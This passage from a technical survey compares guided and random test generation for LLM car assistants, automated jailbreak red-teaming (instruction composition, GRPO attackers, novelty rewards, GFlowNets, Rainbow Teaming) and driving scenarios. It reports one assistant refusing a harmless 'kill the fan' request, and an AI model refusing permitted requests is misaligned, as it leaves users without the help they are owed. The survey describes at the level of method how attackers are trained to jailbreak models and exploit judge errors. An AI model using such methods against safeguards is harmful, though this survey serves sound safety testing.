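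The September comparison also included two diversified versions of STELLAR. Both keep an archive of earlier failures, reward tests that differ from those failures, and regularly replace the worst tests in the population with new ones. STELLAR-D draws the replacements at random, while STELLAR-DS draws several candidates for each place and keeps the one least like the archived failures.

### How many failures each method found

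Each method had two hours per run, and the researchers averaged the results of six runs. They removed near-duplicates before counting. The table shows the failures found when the tested system used GPT-4o.

| System | STELLAR | STELLAR-DS | Combinatorial | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 216 | 114 | 79 | 77 |
| Navigation, open-source | 47 | 42 | 22 | 22 |
| Navigation, BMW | 152 | 134 | 97 | 103 |
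| Car control, open-source | 82 | 43 | 61 | 19 |

ASTRAL found 73 failures in the safety tests, slightly fewer than random sampling. Combinatorial testing also found about as many failures as random sampling, except on the open-source car assistant, where it found three times as many. Across all the models tested on these four systems, STELLAR found between 1.5 and 7.5 times as many failures as random sampling.

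The diversified versions found fewer failures than STELLAR. The paper's text reports no significant difference between them in the safety tests, which is hard to reconcile with its figures. With GPT-4o, STELLAR averaged 216 failures (standard deviation 17), while STELLAR-D averaged 96 (standard deviation 9).

Guidance mostly did not help on BMW's car-control prototype. With GPT-5, the unguided methods, random sampling and combinatorial testing, found 32 and 36 failures, while the guided methods, STELLAR-D and STELLAR-DS, found 31 and 29. With Kimi-K2-Thinking, no guided method was significantly better than the unguided ones. The paper reports a significant advantage for guided search with GPT-4o, but the diversified versions averaged 293 and 278 failures, compared with 281 for random sampling.

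Sorokin and colleagues do not explain this result. With GPT-4o, failures were so common that random sampling found plenty. That cannot be the reason with GPT-5, where guided search had much more room to improve on random sampling. Perhaps the features did not predict which requests would fail, so recombining the most promising tests was no better than sampling new ones at random.

### How varied the failures were

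To compare how varied each method's failures were, the researchers pooled the failures from all methods and clustered similar ones. They then drew random samples of equal size from each method's failures and measured what share of the clusters each sample covered.

| System | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | Combinatorial | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 50% | 60% | 58% | 61% | 65% |
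| Navigation, open-source | 75% | 84% | 86% | 85% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 94% | 98% | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Car control, open-source | 47% | 47% | 50% | 28% | 54% |
| Car control, BMW | 95% | 96% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Average | 72% | 77% | 78% | 73% | 78% |

STELLAR's failures were less varied than random sampling's in the safety tests and on the open-source car assistant. STELLAR-DS matched random sampling's variety on average and found more failures on four of the five systems, so it offers the best compromise here between number and variety. Failure counts alone can be misleading. Combinatorial testing found many more failures than random sampling on the open-source car assistant, but a sample of them covered only about half as many clusters as random sampling's did.

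Reaching a cluster once counts as much as reaching it fifty times, so the researchers also measured how evenly the failures were spread. They used normalised entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K) / ln K

where p₁ to p_K are the shares of failures in each of the K clusters. Ten failures spread evenly over five clusters score 1. If six fall into one cluster and one into each of the others, the score drops to 0.76, although both samples reach every cluster. On average, STELLAR scored 0.85, while STELLAR-DS and random sampling both scored 0.89.

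Comparing equal numbers of failures from each method is right if engineers have time to examine only a fixed number. If they can examine all of them, a search that finds nearly three times as many may still reach more clusters in total. In January, Sorokin and colleagues compared the methods' full sets of failures. For GPT-5-Chat, STELLAR reached 98% of the clusters and random sampling reached 96%. But for DeepSeek-V2-16B, a weaker model, STELLAR reached only 79%, while random sampling reached 89%. Neither comparison includes kinds of failure that every method missed.

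### Were they real failures?

A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the replies. Its F1 score was 0.79 on safety, 0.71 on navigation and 0.96 on car control, where 1 is perfect. F1 measures accuracy by combining the share of flagged replies that are real failures with the share of real failures that the judge flags.

The safety results are the most vulnerable to errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which scored replies to guide the search and afterwards classified which ones were failures. Like a trained attacker, a search can drift towards replies that the judge scores wrongly, so part of STELLAR's lead over random sampling on safety may come from judging errors. This is less of a problem for car control, where a program also compares the car's final settings with the requested ones.

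Some of the failures counted were also minor. In the navigation tests, a reply's score depended 55% on relevance, 30% on directness and 15% on offering a next step, and any score below 0.75 counted as a failure. A relevant reply that offered a next step, such as a helpful follow-up question, would score 0.70 if the judge gave it nothing for directness, so the assistant could fail just for being long-winded.

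Experts checked samples of both the requests and the failures. Two reviewers considered 93.5% of 50 generated navigation requests valid, and 96% of the car control requests. The researchers grouped the failures of BMW's navigation assistant into nine types, and a specialist with seven years of experience considered all nine realistic. Earlier testing had not revealed two of them: misreading a place name when the request contained errors, and showing the user internal technical text. STELLAR found 83% of the failures of the first type and 60% of the second, though it also found most of the failures overall.

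A BMW expert also reviewed failures of the industrial car assistant with GPT-5 and considered all six types realistic. Most often, the assistant carried out only part of a request. Once, it refused to "kill the fan", probably because it took the slang for something malicious. The reviews covered failures of BMW's systems but not those from the safety tests, and they did not compare how realistic each method's failures were.

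### Learning which attack instructions to combine

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares random and learned ways of choosing attacks on language models. It starts from WildTeaming, which picks a harmful request and a known tactic at random from public collections and tells an attacking model to combine them. The 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics form 672 million possible pairs.

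Their method adds a small neural network that learns which pairs work. In each trial, it proceeds as follows:

1. It draws 500 pairs at random.
2. The network predicts a reward for each pair and estimates how uncertain the prediction is.
3. The program draws a random score for each pair from a normal distribution with that mean and uncertainty, and picks the pair with the highest score.
4. The attacking model writes an attack, the tested model replies, and a judge scores the reply 1 for a success or 0 for a failure.
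5. The network learns from the result. If the attack succeeded, the program never uses that exact pair again.

Because the draw is random, uncertain pairs can be chosen over pairs that the network already predicts will work. A single setting controls how wide the distributions are. Zymet and colleagues tested a cautious version that explores widely and an aggressive one that concentrates on what has worked. The table shows the share of 10,000 attacks that succeeded, including those made while the network was still learning.

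| Tested model | Random | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Llama-3-70B | 9% | 16% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18% | 25% | 56% |

The cautious version's successful attacks were about as varied as those from random combination and used 25% to 53% more distinct requests. The aggressive version's attacks were noticeably more alike. Learning added little overhead, since each campaign took about as long as a random one and the network needed only one graphics processor in addition to the six to nine that ran the language models.

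A team can also reuse a warm-up on a different target model. A network trained in the aggressive setting on Mistral-7B succeeded in 25% of its attacks on Llama-3-70B without further training, nearly three times the rate for random combination.

These results have weaknesses similar to those of STELLAR's safety tests. The same judge supplied the rewards and counted the successes, and the paper does not report how much results varied between repeated runs. Zymet and colleagues also tested their method on a public benchmark with a separate judge, where it succeeded on 100% of attack goals against Mistral-7B and 93% against Llama-3-70B. But the method had up to 150 attempts per goal, and an attack that works 1% of the time has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 150 independent attempts. The benchmark comparison also left out random combination, so it does not show how much the learning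 contributed.

### What favours each method

The rarer failures are, the more guided search can improve on random sampling. If 20% of random tests fail, even a perfect search can find only five times as many failures with the same number of tests. The September results fit this pattern. Among the cases with reported STELLAR results, STELLAR found 1.5 to 2.1 times as many failures as random sampling in the four where random sampling found more than 100 per run. In the five where random sampling found fewer than 25, STELLAR found 2.2 to 7.5 times as many. None of these cases involved truly rare failures, since random sampling always found at least 15 per run.

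Guidance also needs a smooth score, one that is similar for similar tests and improves as tests get closer to a failure. Zymet and colleagues' network learned faster when it received descriptions of the texts that placed similar meanings close together. MORLOT, by contrast, treated almost identical traffic situations as unrelated and did no better than random actions. If a system passes every test until a particular combination of conditions makes it fail, the scores cannot direct a search toward that failure. Random sampling is then the better choice because it avoids the overhead of guidance.

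The time needed to choose a test matters only relative to the time needed to run it. One second of planning adds 0.3% to a five-minute driving simulation, but one millisecond of planning doubles the total time for a software test that runs in a millisecond. Random sampling is also easier to run on many computers at once. A search with a population of 20 has to wait for one generation's results before it creates the next, so it can keep at most 20 computers busy.

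Good constraints and weights help random sampling catch up with guided search. In the earlier example, suppose an engineer adds weights that make one random test in 200 fail instead of one in 1,000. Random sampling then needs 200 tests per failure. Guided search needs the equivalent of 300, so it never makes up for its warm-up unless it improves too. Cascade's well-built programs had a similar effect on processor coverage.

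In both language-model comparisons, the random baselines used no sampling weights set by engineers, so the results do not show whether guided search would beat a well-tuned constrained random campaign. A team that is unsure can start with random tests. If the tests find few failures but many near misses, the team can use those tests as the starting population for a guided search.

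## Why do learned adversaries repeat themselves?

A learned adversary repeats itself because its reward depends on how often it succeeds, not on how many different ways it finds to succeed. An attack that already works gets the same reward the hundredth time as the first, while a new idea usually gets none. Training therefore makes successful attacks more common, and one pattern can end up in most of the attacker's output. Researchers have tried several remedies, and the most effective ones need careful tuning or a list of categories written in advance.

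### How a small advantage takes over

Suppose an attacker uses ten styles of attack equally often. One style works 60% of the time and each of the others works 50%. If the attacker copies its successful attacks, the odds that it uses the best style are multiplied by 1.2 (60/50) every round. That style makes up half of all attacks after 12 rounds and 90% after 24, even though the other nine still work half the time.

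The attacker maximizes this reward by dropping the other styles. If π(x) is the probability of writing attack x and r(x) is its success rate, the expected reward is the sum of π(x) × r(x) over all attacks, and no mixture of attacks has a higher expected reward than always using the best one. When several attacks are equally good, every mixture of them has the same expected reward, so the reward doesn't stop the attacker from drifting towards one.

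*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) suggests that learned attackers repeat themselves because training reinforces the few effective prompts they have found and gives no extra reward for finding new ones. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model made the paper's attacker produce more varied but less effective prompts, because the starting model was not good at red teaming.

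### Measuring diversity

Researchers often measure diversity by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and averaging the distance between all pairs of texts. Other measures are the share of failure clusters reached and normalised entropy, which measures how evenly the failures are spread.

These measures can give conflicting results. The table compares three imaginary campaigns that each found 100 failures. Each failure belongs to one of ten possible clusters. For simplicity, the distance between two failures is 0 if they are in the same cluster and 1 if they are not.

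| Failures found | Clusters reached | Normalised entropy | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in each cluster | 100% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 91 in one cluster, 1 in each of the others | 100% | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 50 in each of two clusters | 20% | 0.30 | 0.51 |

An engineer who reads ten randomly chosen failures would see 6.7 clusters on average from the even campaign, but only 1.9 from the concentrated campaign, which has 91 failures in one cluster. The share of clusters reached does not show this difference. Entropy and average distance do, but both rank the campaign that reached only two clusters above the concentrated one, which reached all ten.

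Clusters also depend on where the researchers draw the boundaries. Two attacks that exploit the same weakness can have embeddings that are far apart because the attacks cover different topics.

Engineers ultimately want to know how many distinct root causes the failures have. For a chip or a program, they can fix one bug and rerun the failing tests, and any failures that disappear were probably caused by that bug. This takes a lot of work, and a language model has no single line of code to fix. The closest equivalent is to train the model to refuse one set of attacks, then check which other attacks still work.

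### Measuring the loss during training

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker and a defender together with GRPO, and the attacker settled on a narrow set of framings. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, November 2026) reproduced this narrowing with other models and measured it after every update.

The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, both open models. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests from a public collection, and received a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. After every two attacker updates, the defender learned to refuse some of the attacks that had worked. Tava ran this three times, with 24 attacker updates in each run.

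After each update, the attacker also wrote eight attacks on each of 26 requests that it had not trained on. Tava calculated how much of the original diversity remained:

retention after u updates = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

Here d_b(u) is the average embedding distance between the attacks on request b after u updates, d_b(0) is the same distance for the untrained attacker, and the sums are over the test requests. The formula compares only attacks with the same goal, so it measures variety in method rather than topic. Before the experiment, Tava set the threshold for reduced diversity at 0.75, a loss of a quarter.

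| Run | Retention after 8 updates | After 16 | After 24 | First-attempt success, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4%, 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0%, 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0%, 77% |

All three runs lost more than a third of their diversity while success rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. But diversity rose at first in two of the runs, with retention reaching 1.41 after one update in run 1 and 1.66 after two updates in run 2. A short experiment could therefore have led to the opposite conclusion.

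The attacks also moved towards hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment. It made up 14% of successful training attacks in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. But counting styles would not have revealed all of the narrowing. At the end of run 3, no style accounted for more than 32% of successes, yet retention was as low as in run 1, where one style accounted for 79%.

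Part of the measured loss came from longer attacks, because longer texts tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, final retention was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72.

The design has other weaknesses. Tava stopped the runs partly for budget reasons, but only after seeing that diversity had fallen below the threshold in all of them. Stopping at that point can make the results look more certain than they are. All three runs used the same 26 test requests and one automated judge. The experiment also had no comparison without a learning defender, so it could not show what caused the narrowing.

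### Where the narrowing comes from

The follow-up study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), added that comparison and another in which the attacker learned at half the speed. Each version had one run.

| Version | Retention after 12 updates | After 24 | Attacks that succeeded after 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender learns | 0.891 | 0.552 | 84% |
| Defender stays fixed | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67% |
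| Defender learns, attacker learns at half speed | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53% |

The attacker narrowed even against a fixed defender, and did so sooner than against a learning one. Narrowing therefore doesn't require a defender that learns to block most kinds of attack and leaves the attacker with only a few. The difference in timing is less certain, because the two versions had identical settings for the first two updates and their retention already differed by 0.16 at that point.

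Tava also ruled out two technical explanations. Each update used a random sample of at most 512 attacks, but this does not explain the repetition, because the sampled attacks were about as varied as the full set. Unusually large updates were not the main cause either, since the half-speed attacker's range of attacks narrowed without any such updates.

The remaining evidence suggests that the reward causes the repetition. In the three earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks at all 72 updates, including the first ones. During updates 2 to 12 of the new runs, an attack was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous update had succeeded. Rewarding success therefore favoured attacks that were already similar to one another.

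In the version with a learning defender, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks during updates 7 to 11 and in 83% to 88% during the last four updates. Over the last six updates, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest, a gap similar to the one in the example with ten styles. A diversity measure based on shared three-word sequences barely changed throughout training, so it did not reveal the narrowing.

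This evidence does not prove that the reward caused the narrowing, because Tava never changed the reward. The popular attacks may also have succeeded more often because the judge was biased toward them, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. Adding a reward for variety would be a more direct test.

### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues had already tried such a reward. Their attacker received less reward when a prompt resembled its earlier ones, either in word sequences or in embedding. It also received an entropy bonus for choosing words less predictably.

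Against two models that follow instructions, this attacker found more effective and more varied prompts than ordinary reinforcement learning did. In a simpler text-completion task, the entropy bonus alone helped only slightly. Making the attacker choose words more randomly helped more, but still far less than the novelty rewards. Bullwinkel and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried a method that kept the attacker's word choices random. Its dominant strategy stayed the same, since an attacker can vary its wording a great deal without changing its approach.

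A novelty reward can also lead an attacker to more of the judge's mistakes. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from a Llama 2 chat model with extensive safety training. But in their highest-scoring published example, the judge, a toxicity classifier, gave a 94% probability of toxicity to a reply that politely said a language model could not feasibly become a doctor. The other three published replies are also odd but mild.

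Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested the same novelty method on the same Llama 2 model with a different judge and found no successful attacks (*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*). The different judges may partly explain the disagreement.

Novelty rewards can also make training unstable. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from April 2026, NVIDIA researchers rewarded attacks for differing from a fixed collection written by the untrained model. In one run, this slightly reduced success on familiar goals but improved success on new ones. The successful attacks were also more varied than the untrained model's. Adding the same reward to the settings that had previously worked best made training collapse, and very few attacks succeeded.

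The researchers gave success and diversity equal weight and lacked the computing power to try other weights. Each result came from a single run. The reward compared attacks only with the fixed collection, not with each other, so an attacker could have earned it by repeating one unusual attack.

### Giving the attacker a subject or a style

The same study found much milder narrowing than Tava did when it trained models without the diversity reward. The untrained model's successful attacks were only slightly more varied on average than those of the trained models. Among the trained models, the more successful ones tended to produce more varied attacks.

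The attackers' instructions may explain the difference. Each of the 36,220 training prompts gave NVIDIA's attacker a specific example of the goal and a suggested way to disguise the request, so it had less freedom to settle on a single attack. Tava's attacker received no suggested strategies. No experiment has compared the two approaches directly, and the studies used different models and measures.

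*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) also separates choosing attack goals from writing the attacks. Automated methods first generate a varied list of goals, and a model then learns to write effective attacks for them. The attacker cannot abandon a difficult goal for an easier one, but it can still use the same method of attack for every goal.

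An archive can preserve variety in style as well. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, arrange attacks in a grid, with risk categories along one side and attack styles along the other. Each cell holds the best attack found so far for that combination. The search repeats four steps:

1. It picks a stored attack and a target cell.
2. A language model rewrites the attack to fit the target cell.
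3. The search compares the new attack with the one already in the cell.
4. It keeps the better of the two.

Attacks compete only within a cell, so a very effective attack on one topic cannot replace a weaker attack on another topic. With a small change, though, it may also work on a related topic.

The grid has the same weakness as a coverage list for a chip. People choose the categories in advance, so nothing directs the search toward kinds of attack that nobody listed. Filling every cell also guarantees a perfect entropy score over those categories, even if many cells contain the same trick. Each cell holds one attack, so a ten-by-ten grid holds at most 100. *RainbowPlus* (2025) removes this limit by letting a cell keep every attack that scores above a threshold.

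### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each attack with probability proportional to its reward. Suppose one attack has a reward of 1 and three others have rewards of 0.9 each. Ordinary reinforcement learning eventually favours the first attack, while a GFlowNet should produce the first 27% of the time and each of the others 24% of the time.

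Lee and colleagues used a reward of the form

R(x) = s(x)^(1/β) × p(x)^(1/γ)

where s is the judge's score for the reply, p is the probability that the starting model would write the prompt, and β and γ control how much each one counts. The setting of β makes a big difference. With β = 1, a prompt that scores 0.9 is 1.8 times as likely as an equally natural one that scores 0.5. With β = 0.1, it is 357 times as likely, and the attacker concentrates on its best prompts again.

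This was hard to tune for models with safety training, where successful attacks are rare, so Lee and colleagues added another stage. They collected the effective, natural-sounding prompts that the GFlowNet had found during training, then trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them all equally. In one test, the added stage took about two hours, compared with 42 hours for the GFlowNet stage. The table shows how often prompts from attackers trained against Gemma 2B succeeded against it and three other models.

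| Attacker | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 98% | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| Novelty reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 12% | 5% | 6% | 44% |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85% | 27% | 30% | 67% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning had the highest success rate on its own target because it wrote almost the same prompt every time. That prompt failed completely on nine of the ten other models in the full experiment. A high success rate can therefore come from exploiting a single weakness in the target.

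Lee and colleagues also trained copies of Gemma to refuse each method's attacks. The copy trained on attacks from the two-stage method was the most robust to attacks from the other reinforcement-learning methods, while all the other copies remained vulnerable to the two-stage attacks. This is better evidence than embedding distance that attacks exploit distinct weaknesses, although a model can easily learn to resist an attacker that repeats one prompt.

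GFlowNets can still collapse. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, blame unstable training, which noisy rewards make worse. An ordinary GFlowNet has to estimate the total reward of all possible prompts to turn rewards into probabilities. Their method avoids this by comparing prompts in pairs, because the total cancels out:

π(x) / π(y) = R(x) / R(y)

They report more stable training and better results for both success and diversity.

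Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, tried the two-stage method on newer small models. Compared with an attacker that had only learned to imitate example attacks, the method produced attacks that were both more successful (79% versus 8%) and more varied (average similarity of 0.54 versus 0.62), although the researchers still consider the similarity high.

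### Training against several defenders

An attacker that faces several defenders with different weaknesses cannot rely on a trick that works on only one of them. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a varied collection of learning defenders and says this forced it to find stronger and more diverse attacks. But OpenAI's announcement gives no measurement of how diverse those attacks are, and Tava's follow-up suggests that one learning defender may only delay the attacker's narrowing to a few attacks.

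The defenders also have to differ in which prompts work on them, because the attacker can still repeat a prompt that works on all of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest using a diverse pool of defenders but did not test the idea.

### Are the failures from random sampling more varied?

Random sampling does not narrow over time, because earlier successes do not influence later tests. Its inputs are as varied as the constraints and weights allow, but the failures it finds may be less varied. Suppose 0.91% of valid inputs trigger one kind of failure and 0.01% trigger each of nine others. On average, 10,000 random tests would then find 91 failures of the common kind and one of each rare kind, as in the uneven campaign above. Each rare kind would have a 37% chance of not appearing in any one campaign, so a campaign would find 6.7 of the ten kinds on average.

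In practice, random sampling has done well at finding diverse failures. When Sorokin and colleagues compared methods using samples of equal size, the failures from random sampling covered as many clusters on average as those from the best diversified search. They had noted earlier that randomised methods may explore failures more broadly than methods that optimise for failure. These results depend on the features, which people had listed in advance.

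Varied inputs and varied outputs are also different goals. Hong and colleagues tested an attacker that was rewarded when the target's replies differed from one another. Its prompts were less varied than those of the attacker with novelty rewards, because a few familiar prompts can produce many different replies. Conversely, diversified search can find very differently worded requests that make the target fail for the same reason.

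Engineers can make random sampling reach rare failures more often by first choosing a category, with equal probability for each, and then drawing a test from it. This spreads the tests evenly over the categories, as an archive does, but needs no feedback. They can also have a learned attacker write the test once the category is fixed, which limits how far it can drift towards the subject it would otherwise write about most.

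## Could the failures found happen in real use?

Many of the failures a test campaign finds could never happen in real use, even if every test satisfied the constraints. To tell whether a failure could happen, engineers need to check four things: whether the situation is physically possible, whether the people and vehicles in it behave plausibly, whether a competent system would have avoided the failure, and whether the failure also occurs outside the simulator or test harness (the software that runs the tests and imitates the system's surroundings). For driving, researchers have good methods for the first three checks. There is much less evidence on the fourth, and it suggests that only some simulated failures also happen on the road.

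### Four tests of realism

The table gives examples of tests that could satisfy the written rules but still be unrealistic. In these examples, the language model is an assistant that answers a company's customer emails.

| Test of realism | Driving test that fails it | Language-model test that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | A pedestrian goes from standing still to running at 5 m/s in a tenth of a second. | Hostile text appears in an email's delivery time, which the company's own server fills in. |
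| Plausible behaviour | A driver on an empty road keeps swerving at the tested car. | A customer sends 400 slightly different versions of one complaint in an hour. |
| Avoidable | A pedestrian steps out from behind a truck, five metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. | The assistant must write only in English and quote every complaint word for word, and a complaint arrives in French. |
| Reproducible | The simulated laser scanner returns too few points for the car to detect a cyclist, but a real one would return enough. | The assistant refunds the wrong order because the imitation database returned an incomplete record. |

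For a language model, "physically possible" means that somebody could get the text to the model in that form.

Engineers should respond differently to each problem. They can add a constraint to exclude impossible tests. If a failure occurs only in the simulator, they should fix the simulator. Some collisions are unavoidable, because a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 12 metres to stop even if it immediately brakes at 8 m/s². Such a collision reveals little about the car's decisions, although it can still show whether the car braked to soften the impact. Failures that depend on implausible behaviour are the hardest to dismiss, because people do sometimes behave strangely, including on purpose.

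### Starting from human driving

One way to keep a driving adversary plausible is to let it choose only among actions that a model of human driving considers likely. *SaFeR* does this with a model trained on Waymo's traffic recordings. Twice a second, the adversary's car chooses one of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate:

1. The driving model picks out the 20 most likely combinations.
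2. A second network estimates whether the tested car could still avoid a collision after each one, if it drove as well as possible.
3. Among the combinations that leave a way out, the program chooses the one that brings the adversary closest to the tested car. If none does, it chooses the one that comes nearest to leaving a way out.

The researchers ran each scenario in two ways. First, the tested car replayed its recorded path without reacting, which showed whether the adversary had created a danger. Then a driving program called DiffusionPlanner drove the car, which showed whether the danger was avoidable. They measured realism as the divergence between the distribution of the adversary's speeds and that of the same car's speeds in the original recording. A divergence of 0 means the two distributions are identical. The table shows results on Waymo's data.

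| Version | Collisions during replay | Scenarios the planner solved | Speed divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 |
| Without the limit on unavoidable collisions | 82.7% | 52.7% | 0.187 |
| 10 likely actions instead of 20 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 |
| 100 likely actions instead of 20 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 |
| ADV-BMT, an earlier method | 91.5% | 32.4% | 0.251 |

The limit on unavoidable collisions reduced the share of scenarios that DiffusionPlanner could not solve from 47% to 13.5%, while the adversary stayed almost as dangerous. A better planner might have solved some of the remaining 13.5%. DiffusionPlanner also drove the tested car in some of the simulations used to train the limit, so the limit may partly reflect what this planner can handle. A high solution rate can also come from harmless scenarios, as happened in the version with 10 actions.

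The restriction to likely actions applies to each half-second separately. If every action is a tenth as likely as the most likely one, after five seconds the path is ten billion times less likely than the most likely path. An adversary can therefore make a series of fairly ordinary choices that add up to something no driver would do.

### Learning from real crashes

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain very few crashes, so a model trained on them may treat the behaviour that leads to a crash as unrealistic. Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this in *RCG* by using surveillance videos. They selected 144 crash scenes with 385 road users from about 1,000 videos, leaving out collisions that nobody could have avoided. Software reconstructed each road user's path, and people labelled the manoeuvres as safe, neutral or unsafe.

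The researchers used these labels to refine a model that measures how similar two pieces of driving are. To create a test, another model proposes 32 paths for the adversary. The program keeps the six that come closest to the tested car, then chooses the one most similar to known unsafe driving. Those unsafe examples come from the ordinary recordings, and the crashes affect only how the similarity model judges similarity.

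Stoler and colleagues added this selection step to two existing adversaries, CAT and SEAL. They measured realism with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution has to shift to match another. The distance for acceleration fell from 0.160 to 0.117 with SEAL and from 0.291 to 0.281 with CAT, while the distance for turning hardly changed. The tests also became easier, and the tested cars completed 39% of them, up from 32–33%.

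This distance compares the adversary's behavior with what the same car did in the original recording, where there was no crash, so an exact copy of a real crash could score badly. Stoler and colleagues call the measure a "rough proxy" and also looked at how the cars collided. Their method produced more near misses and glancing impacts, and fewer cars driving straight into the tested one.

Training driving systems on the tests gave more useful evidence. Systems trained without an adversary crashed in 39.0% of scenarios and left the road in 24.9%. Training against CAT reduced crashes to 28.5% but raised road departures to 34.7%, so the systems completed only slightly more scenarios. They seem to have learned to swerve too readily. With the new selection step, crashes were almost unchanged at 28.6%, and road departures fell to 31.0%.

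Across both adversaries, success rates improved by an average of 9.2% in relative terms, or three to four percentage points. Results varied a lot between training runs, but the improvement suggests that training on unrealistic tests can do harm.

### Adjusting the level of danger

Some purposes need more extreme tests than others. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025), users can choose the balance between danger and realism without retraining the adversary. The researchers trained two copies of a model that generates paths for cars. One copy learned to give more weight to danger and the other to realism, but both learned to prefer any path that obeys the map over any that doesn't. The program then blends the parameters of the two copies:

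θ = (1 − λ) × θ(realism) + λ × θ(danger)

where λ is between 0 and 1. The table shows results at three settings and for CAT. The last three columns come from tests in which the tested car replayed a recording, and lower values mean more realistic driving.

| Adversary | Hits a car replaying a recording | Hits a car that reacts | Behaviour penalty | Acceleration distance | Speed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
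| Least dangerous setting | 16% | 11% | 0.33 | 1.46 | 9.31 |
| Middle setting | 50% | 14% | 0.48 | 1.52 | 8.47 |
| Most dangerous setting | 76% | 28% | 1.43 | 2.10 | 8.09 |
| CAT | 95% | 30% | 8.94 | 1.56 | 7.23 |

Most of the collisions at the most dangerous setting depend on the tested car not reacting, so the 28% figure is more useful for anyone testing a real driving system.

The realism measures also give conflicting results. CAT's behaviour penalty is six times that of the adjustable adversary at its most dangerous setting, but CAT's speeds and accelerations are closer to recorded traffic. As the adjustable adversary gets more dangerous, its accelerations become less like the recordings while its speeds become more like them. Nie and colleagues suggest that their adversary scores worse on distance from the recordings because it finds coherent situations that are rare in them. That may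 be right, but almost any strange driving could be defended in the same way. Their adversary also has an advantage on the behaviour penalty, because its training rewarded that kind of realism.

All the distances in these three studies measure similarity to recorded traffic. They don't measure whether an action has a reason, so a car that brakes hard for no reason can have the same distribution of accelerations as one that brakes for a red light.

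People can judge behaviour in context. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write dangerous scenarios based on traffic rules, driving-test questions and common types of crash. Thirty licensed drivers watched 40 videos of these scenarios and rated their plausibility at 4.77 out of 5 on average. The drivers did not rate videos of real traffic or of other methods' scenarios, so it is hard to know how good that score is. The expert reviews of BMW's in-car assistants had a similar limitation.

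### What could a careful driver have prevented?

Regulators have their own test of whether a failure counts. UN Regulation 157, in force since 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020), covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. Such a system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". ISO 34502, an international standard for scenario-based testing of automated driving, uses the same idea.

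"Foreseeable" refers to the situations the car might meet. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses driving data to work out a range for each parameter of a scenario, such as the speed of the other car. It leaves for future work the question of how rare a situation must be before it stops being foreseeable.

Whether a scenario is preventable depends on how well a human would have driven. According to the European Commission's *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the regulation provides two driver models for separating preventable scenarios from unpreventable ones in three types of motorway event. For some situations without specific rules, a copy of the regulation on Lexploria refers to what "a competent and careful human driver" could do.

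Small differences between driver models can change whether a collision counts as preventable. If a car cuts in 15 metres ahead while the tested car is closing at 10 m/s, a driver who takes one second to react needs to brake at 10 m/s², while one who takes 0.75 seconds needs only 6.7 m/s². If the model limits braking to 8 m/s², the driver must react within 0.875 seconds to avoid the collision.

A human standard can also be too lenient for a machine. If an automated car can react in 0.2 seconds, it could easily prevent this collision, even if a person could not according to the model. *SaFeR*'s limit avoids this problem because it is based on the best possible driving, but a trained network estimates that limit and may be wrong. Engineers can use both standards, treating a collision that a careful person would have avoided as a serious fault and one that only ideal driving would have avoided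 as a chance to improve.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt a lane-keeping system from Regulation 157 if the system is already approved under the new UN regulation for automated driving systems.

### From the simulator to the road

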